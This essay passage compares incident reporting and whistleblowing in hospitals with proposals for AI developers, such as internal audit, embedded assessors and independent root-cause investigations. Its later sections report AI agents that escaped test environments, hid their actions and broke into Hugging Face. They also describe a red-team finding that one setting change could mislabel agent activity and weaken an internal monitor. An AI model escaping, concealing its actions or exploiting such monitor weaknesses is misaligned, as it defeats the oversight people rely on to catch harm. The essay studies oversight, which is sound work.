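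More recent research is inconclusive. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety, the belief that people can speak candidly at work, with objective measures of patient safety. Five reported a significant link. One of these, covering 47 workgroups at a hospital, found fewer reported errors in groups where people felt safer, the opposite of Edmondson's result.

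Both results could be good news, because an open team may report more errors at first and then make fewer as it learns from them. But because the theory fits both more reports and fewer, it does little to help a manager interpret a single error count.

### Comparing reports with patient records

The best-known comparison is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It began with a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and billing-code checks identified suspicious cases, and doctors then read those records in full and found 302 injuries from medical care, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death.

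The inspectors asked each hospital whether its reporting system contained the event. Hospitals responded about 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, about 14%. Staff were no better at reporting the worst cases. The systems contained two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

The true figure could be somewhat higher, because hospitals were searching for two-year-old reports and may have hesitated to hand over documents that could be used in a lawsuit. The 14% is also a share of all harm in the sample, including harm that nobody could have prevented, such as some side effects of necessary drugs. Staff may have reported a different share of mistakes.

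Other studies found even lower rates. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) examined records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found that staff had reported 10 of 498 injuries, or 2%. Adding patients' complaints and legal claims raised the total to 18. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Whittington and colleagues, 2011) found that voluntary reports and a set of federal safety indicators missed 90% of the harm at three leading American hospitals. A 2016 review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, estimated that voluntary reporting catches about 4% of harm.

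The Dutch staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned the injuries that the reviewers found. Staff often report departures from procedure, many of which hurt nobody, while record reviewers look for injuries. A low capture rate therefore shows that reports are a bad way to count harm, though they may still be useful for finding hazards.

HHS OIG repeated its study with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals therefore captured about 35%, compared with 14% a decade earlier. But the later study also counted events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reporting, and hospitals had most often found the events by reviewing records or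 monitoring patients in real time. The improvement may have little to do with staff becoming more willing to report.

### Why staff did not report

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators explained why each missing report had not been filed. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not seen the event as something to report, often because there was no obvious error or because the injury was common or a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed that a colleague would do it.

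These figures suggest that failure to recognize events was a bigger obstacle to reporting than lack of diligence. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually reported, the capture rate would have risen only to 38%. They reported every patient fall in the sample, a common focus of hospital safety efforts, but only one of 17 injuries involving catheters, which are a frequent cause of harm. Diane Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance describes this well, and the OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board in May 2026 may have had the same difficulty.

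The inspectors interviewed hospital administrators, and none of their hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. HHS OIG recommended creating one, and federal agencies agreed. Thirteen years later, in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG was still asking for common definitions of harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that some hospitals told staff to record only events that led to serious injury or death.

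Administrators hardly mention fear in these explanations, but a nurse who kept quiet to avoid punishment is unlikely to have told the risk manager. Staff surveys give a different impression. In a 2018 patient safety survey of hundreds of American hospitals, run by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, on average only 47% of answers about whether the hospital avoided punishing errors were positive. That was the lowest score of the 12 areas in the survey, up from 44% in 2012. Both fear and failure to recognize harm probably matter, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

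### From a report to a regulator

The two American studies also followed events after staff recorded them. The table combines their findings with figures on outside reporting from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
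| Captured by the hospital | 40 | 94 |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change in policy or practice | 5 | 11 |
| Required to be reported outside the hospital | 35 of all 293, under state rules | 15 of the 94 captured, under state or federal rules |
| Reported outside | 3 | 5 of those 15 |

The 2008 figures are unusually direct evidence of where reporting fails. State rules required hospitals to report 35 events, and they reported three. HHS OIG found that hospitals had not identified most of the 35, so for those events nobody decided whether to tell the state.

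In the 2018 figures, the failure came later in the process. Hospitals had captured all 15 events but reported only five of them externally. Two of the ten unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Some staff wrongly believed that an event did not meet the reporting criteria, and some hospitals could not determine whether they had reported an event. HHS OIG partly blamed confusion about the rules and did not accuse the hospitals of hiding anything. The numbers are small, but a law requiring hospitals to disclose events externally clearly does not ensure that they do so.

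Information was also delayed between departments. In the 2008 sample, 11 of the 40 captured events were recorded in specialized systems, such as a log of skin wounds, that the hospital's safety staff could not see immediately. In one case, they learned of an injury only from a summary at the end of the month.

### Bristol: a warning that reached the chief executive

Hospital leaders can also resist a warning that reaches them. Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, was worried that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance. He later collected figures on deaths and showed them to colleagues, but the operations continued.

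One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the hospital's medical director for part of this period, so anyone who took the problem to the most senior doctor in management was complaining to a man whose own results were in question. Roylance, himself a doctor, believed that clinicians should judge clinical matters.

On the evening of January 11, 1995, doctors met to discuss whether to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday the next day. Bolsin objected, but the others agreed to go ahead. Joshua died during the operation. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy concluded in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one had died after heart surgery at Bristol than expected at a typical unit. By then, Britain's medical regulator had struck Roylance and Wisheart off the register.

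Bolsin had already written to the chief executive, so a better reporting form would have made little difference. He needed someone with authority over the surgeons and no stake in their reputation. The case resembles the complaints about monitoring that OpenAI's executives answered in 2026, though at Bristol a later inquiry could compare the warning with years of death rates.

### England's speak-up guardians

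A second English scandal, the severe neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009, led to a new kind of job. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, filed nearly 100 incident reports about poor care and staff falsifying waiting times, and colleagues threatened her. In 2013, Robert Francis's public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, found that the trust's board had not listened enough to patients and staff.

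Francis then reviewed how the National Health Service (NHS) treats staff who raise concerns. On his recommendation, every NHS trust in England appointed a Freedom to Speak Up guardian. Staff can take a concern to the guardian instead of to their manager. The guardian helps them raise it with someone who can act, watches for retaliation, and has access to the chief executive and the board. Guardians do not normally investigate cases themselves.

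Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. Supporters treat this increase as a sign of trust, and they may be right. But many concerns are about bullying or working relationships, and the total doesn't measure how many dangers guardians helped remove.

The NHS staff survey provides a check on these claims. About 62% of staff said in 2021 that they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, and the share was almost the same in 2024. Only about half were confident that their employer would address a concern. The survey cannot show what would have happened without guardians, especially after a pandemic, but it shows no sign of a large change in attitudes across the service. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review for the government recommended closing the national office that oversaw the guardians but keeping the guardians at each trust.

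Guardians work for the organization that staff are complaining about, so they can more easily get a meeting with the chief executive but find it harder to press a complaint against them. At Bristol, a guardian could have taken Bolsin's figures to the board, but the board would still have had to overrule its senior managers to act on them.

### Mersey Care's restorative program

Mersey Care, an NHS trust near Liverpool that provides mental health care, began in 2016 to replace many disciplinary investigations of staff with a restorative approach developed with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Managers ask who was hurt, what those people need and who should provide it. A nurse who gave the wrong dose might now meet the patient's family and help redesign the procedure. Previously, the trust might have suspended her for months.

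Disciplinary cases and suspensions fell sharply. In *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), Kaur and colleagues estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs. Two of the five authors were the trust's chief executive and its head of human resources, and the study had no comparison group.

Disciplinary cases did fall, partly because the trust chose to open fewer of them. This spared many staff a frightening process that often ended with no action against them. The savings do not show whether patients became safer or staff disclosed more of their mistakes.

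### Too many reports and too little feedback

Critics argue that hospitals have put collecting incident reports ahead of learning from them. Carl Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) argues that medicine copied aviation's reporting systems but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Howell and colleagues found that by 2013 staff at English hospitals were filing more than a million reports a year. Reading a million reports for 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 156 people, not counting any time spent investigating.

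About 70% of the English reports described no harm to the patient. A hospital that ignores these reports loses warnings that came without anyone being hurt, but giving them all equal attention can cause it to miss a serious one. Defenders of reporting say analysts can look for patterns in minor incidents and save full investigations for the few that could reveal a new hazard. The administrators HHS OIG interviewed knew that their systems missed a great deal, but valued them because staff could explain circumstances that a patient's record leaves out.

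The lack of feedback is harder to defend. Nurses who spend 20 minutes on a form and never hear about it again have good reason to think the next one will be futile. Morrison and Milliken found that this belief explains much of the silence at work. In Howell and colleagues' data, hospitals that told staff about changes received somewhat more reports, though the link was weak and the causation may run in either direction. A short reply explaining why nothing will change takes little time and at least shows that someone read the report.

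### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give a patient, Charlene Murphey, the sedative Versed. When she could not find it in an electronic medicine cabinet, she used an override and took out vecuronium instead, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it.

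The hospital dismissed Vaught and did not report the error to state or federal regulators as it should have. The regulators learned of it in 2018 from an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged her the following year, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The American Nurses Association and other nursing organizations warned that the verdict against Vaught would lead colleagues to hide their errors. The fear is reasonable, because a hospital's promise of fair treatment does not bind a prosecutor, and the argument did not depend on Vaught being blameless. Evidence that reporting fell is much harder to find, and a national fall would be difficult to distinguish from the effects of the pandemic.

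Prosecutors replied that Vaught had proceeded despite several warnings, including one on the vial's cap that it contained a paralyzing agent. A just culture still allows punishment for recklessness, so a conviction can be consistent with it. Vaught's lawyers argued that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides routinely. If so, at least her use of the override would be closer to what David Marx calls at-risk behavior than to recklessness. While the jury had to judge her conduct, the hospital also needed to know how many of her colleagues worked the same way.

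In 2024 Kentucky passed a law protecting health workers from criminal prosecution for harm caused by their mistakes, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Employers could not have promised nurses this protection themselves. Such a law might not have protected Vaught, because prosecutors could still have argued that ignoring so many warnings was grossly negligent.

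## Proposals for AI companies: internal audit, embedded assessors and just culture

An AI company can change who sees a finding and how it treats the person who reports one, though it cannot protect its staff from prosecution the way Kentucky protected health workers. Some proposals would let the board or outsiders see the evidence directly, so that a finding can reach them even if a manager misjudges it. Others aim to make staff more willing to report.

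### Internal audit

Most listed companies divide the work of managing risk among three groups, according to Schuett. The teams that make and sell products are responsible for the risks those products create. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help those teams and challenge them. Internal auditors are separate from both groups and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

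A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how far it can trust that account. At an AI developer, auditors could check whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable, hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security, and attend meetings to see whether staff are following the safety framework. When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit team.

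Internal audit would mainly help with triage and with getting findings from leadership to the board. Suppose an incident team closes 400 reports in a quarter, eight of them serious. If an auditor rereads 40 closed reports chosen at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is among them. Rereading 100 raises the chance to 90%. Finding one is often enough, because it gives the auditor a reason to look at the rest.

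The auditor still has to recognize a serious report. That would have been fairly easy with Shane Jones's report, which Microsoft closed because it did not involve an attack on the company's network. But an auditor can only review reports that someone has filed, and the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May 2026 may never have filed one.

Schuett also suggests that staff could take concerns to internal auditors. An engineer might think a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to an auditor, who does not work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board, and sensitive details would stay inside the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal audit, but developers could use the help. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*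 reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. OpenAI has since revised its policy.

Schuett uses the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a cautionary example, but admits that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. The doubt is reasonable. An auditor could probably have established in a day how many of the GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had approved, which would have given the directors evidence to show the staff who were demanding an explanation. But much of the directors' complaint was about whether they could trust Altman at all, and an audit of risk management would not have covered his dealings with individual directors.

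The most serious weakness of internal audit is that executives often find informal ways to influence it. For example, an auditor who hopes to move into management has a reason to be lenient with managers. Schuett proposes using external auditors and independent testers as well.

Audits can also delay a release by weeks or months. Schuett replies that rushing can cost a company more, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example does not quite fit, because an auditor who reviews how a company manages risk would not necessarily catch a factual error in a demonstration.

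### Outside assessors who work inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that developers let independent evaluators work in their offices with much the same access as employees in similar jobs. The evaluators could attack the systems that monitor AI agents, read incident logs, interview staff and attend meetings. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and the largest American banks have government examiners on site all the time.

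In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitor much less likely to check it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee also found several new vulnerabilities.

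These trials are good evidence that outsiders can notice problems staff have missed, but weaker evidence that they can get bad news past a reluctant executive. Both companies had invited people to look for flaws in their monitoring, and fixing such a flaw costs far less than canceling a release.

Embedded assessors could also help with triage, because Charnock and colleagues want them to check whether staff review alerts properly and pass them on. An assessor at OpenAI on June 27 could have asked why the hacking test was still running. Staff may also tell assessors about concerns they have not raised with their managers. The paper lists this as a risk for developers, but it may be one of the best reasons to have assessors on site. Staff could instead become guarded or move sensitive conversations to channels that assessors cannot see.

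Developers have reason to worry about their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they did not reach sensitive information. Having assessors use company laptops and limiting what they can take out of the office would reduce the risk. Assessors could also agree to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

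The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a company that fears a similar order may prefer not to have such a report written. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting assessors continuously, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The assessors' usefulness will depend on their contracts, which need to specify what the assessors can see and publish.

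### Where an assessor takes a serious finding

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of escalation:

1. The assessor reports to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to review the findings and oversee the company's response.
2. If a concern is serious or the company has not resolved it, the assessor takes it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
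3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the assessor sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

The safety official may want to play a finding down or may lack the power to act on it, so the assessor needs a way to reach the board. However, the board might not be independent of management. Charnock and colleagues do not work out how serious a concern must be before it moves up a level. This gap matters because people have often failed to pass on a finding when its seriousness was a matter of judgment.

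Escalation to the government is the hardest level to set up while access is voluntary. A developer that admits assessors risks being reported by them, which its competitors can avoid by keeping assessors out. If assessors insist on the right to contact a regulator, some developers may refuse to host them or show them less. The paper therefore recommends starting with escalation only as far as the board, and lists government escalation among the improvements to pursue next.

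A law could remove this problem by making access compulsory. Bank examiners don't need a bank's consent, so a bank can't avoid them by offering less access than its rivals. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its terms. An annual audit is much narrower than a permanent presence, but it shows that a state can require outside scrutiny.

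Until there is such a law for embedded assessors, publication is a partial substitute. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Because a quarterly report is too slow for an imminent danger, they also want contracts to preserve each assessor's right to go to the authorities as a whistleblower.

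### Independent root-cause investigations

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 cases at four companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In some of these cases, the agents escaped test environments or hid what they had done.

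According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause, perhaps a training run that had rewarded similar behavior, and judge whether the company's planned repairs would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. In some cases the company could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared.

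The records would help staff judge which findings are significant. A tester who sees one agent leave its test environment may dismiss it as a quirk, but would find that harder if the log showed nine similar cases that month. An independent investigation would also give outsiders an account the company had not written.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have moved on to a newer model. METR accepts this and suggests publishing a narrower account of the basic facts first. A bigger problem is that nearly all of METR's questions, as The Decoder describes them, are about the models. The outside inquiry at OpenAI had a similar focus and far less access than METR wants. But the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the TWA crash near Dulles also covered what the aviation regulator had known beforehand and what it had done about it.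 AI investigators could also ask who first saw the behavior, whom they told and why the test continued. This would take little extra time because they would already be interviewing staff.

### Support and surveys for staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, supports people who are deciding whether to report a concern. This support is particularly helpful to those who do not know which reporting channels exist or what happened to others who used them. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

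AIWI has published a collection of cases covering six named people and 16 anonymous ones. In most of the cases, as AIWI describes them, the person raised the concern internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. The collection cannot show how often internal reporting works, because a person whose manager listened would have little reason to go to a journalist. It does suggest that companies usually get a chance to respond before a concern becomes public.

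AIWI is also surveying staff, which could help fill this gap. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The main questionnaire takes about five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI asks whether people know of concerns someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it.

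AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives no number of respondents and no results. The results will come only from people who chose to take part. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and the most frightened may not answer. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, AIWI asks questions that only insiders could answer and monitors how people move through the survey. The same page promises "no metadata collection," which is hard to reconcile with that monitoring, and nervous employees may well notice the conflict.

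*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. These workers may include many people who have never tested an advanced model, so the result may not apply to the laboratories. But laboratory staff could plausibly also fear looking foolish or difficult in front of colleagues, and a legal ban on retaliation does little to address that fear.

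### The case for just culture

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers build a culture in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns. It describes aviation's just culture as one without retaliation for reporting problems, but omits that just culture still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations. A company that adopts just culture has to decide in advance which acts it will treat as honest mistakes and which it will punish.

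The best argument for just culture is that some dangerous failures at AI companies begin with an ordinary mistake. At Anthropic, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms for about 11 months. If an engineer had discovered after two months that they had chosen the wrong setting, and had expected to be blamed, they might have corrected it quietly, and nobody would have checked what the models had told contractors in the meantime. An engineer who expected fair treatment would have had much less reason to hide the mistake.

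Near misses also seem common enough to learn from, given METR's 44 cases. It takes a company almost no effort to tell the people who reported a near miss what changed as a result.

The same approach suits the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised that the hacking test could continue. Under James Reason's substitution test, the question is whether other trained responders, seeing the same alert, would have given the same advice. If most would have, punishing the staff would mainly lead the next team to write less down. OpenAI would do better to change the instructions, as it largely did.

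Most developers' published frameworks contain little about any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on risk culture, and eight received 10% or less. Microsoft and NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, while Anthropic received 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. The scores cover only what companies have written, so a company whose staff speak freely could still score badly. NVIDIA earned credit for interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk, which can uncover findings that engineers did not think worth reporting.

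### The case against just culture

Just culture protects people who admit mistakes, but many alarming findings are not anyone's mistake. A tester who discovers that a model lies, for example, has done the job well. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, said that similar misbehavior at several developers should be taken extremely seriously because the problem may not be limited to one company. The article also quotes the opposing view that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident, such as placing an agent built to hack in a flawed test environment. Just culture fits those decisions well, but it offers less to the tester, who mostly needs someone to take the result seriously.

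AI companies also have no equivalent of NASA, which receives pilots' reports but cannot punish pilots. An AI company's hotline usually belongs to the employer. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers exposed the dangers of this kind of self-policing. The dismissals could be consistent with just culture if, as OpenAI says, the three broke clear rules, but their colleagues cannot check whether they did.

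An outside body could receive reports from several developers, remove the names and warn the other developers. METR has already handled confidential information from four companies, so secrecy need not rule this out. But removing names would protect the people who report less than it does in aviation, because so few people see a particular test result. The outside body might have to combine several reports before sharing anything, which would delay urgent warnings.

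Aviation and AI also differ in how much a report can cost the company. A pilot's report about a misleading chart usually costs the airline little, so its executives have no strong reason to resist it. A finding about an AI developer's most important model can delay the product the company's revenue depends on, and the executives who would have to approve the delay have the most to lose. Promising not to punish the tester does not change the executives' incentives. Aviation has the same weakness when a finding threatens a whole product, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX.

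Just culture is least useful when leaders have heard a warning and rejected it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring had already spoken up, as Stephen Bolsin had at Bristol. Supporters can fairly reply that just culture was never meant to solve this problem, and that a company still needs it for findings that get lost before they reach leaders.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. It says a good culture makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one when safety requires it. At an AI company, that could mean letting a tester stop a test without first persuading an executive. Testers would stop some tests for no good reason, and an executive could restart them but would have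 to do so openly. A warning in an email, by contrast, can fail because nobody acts on it.
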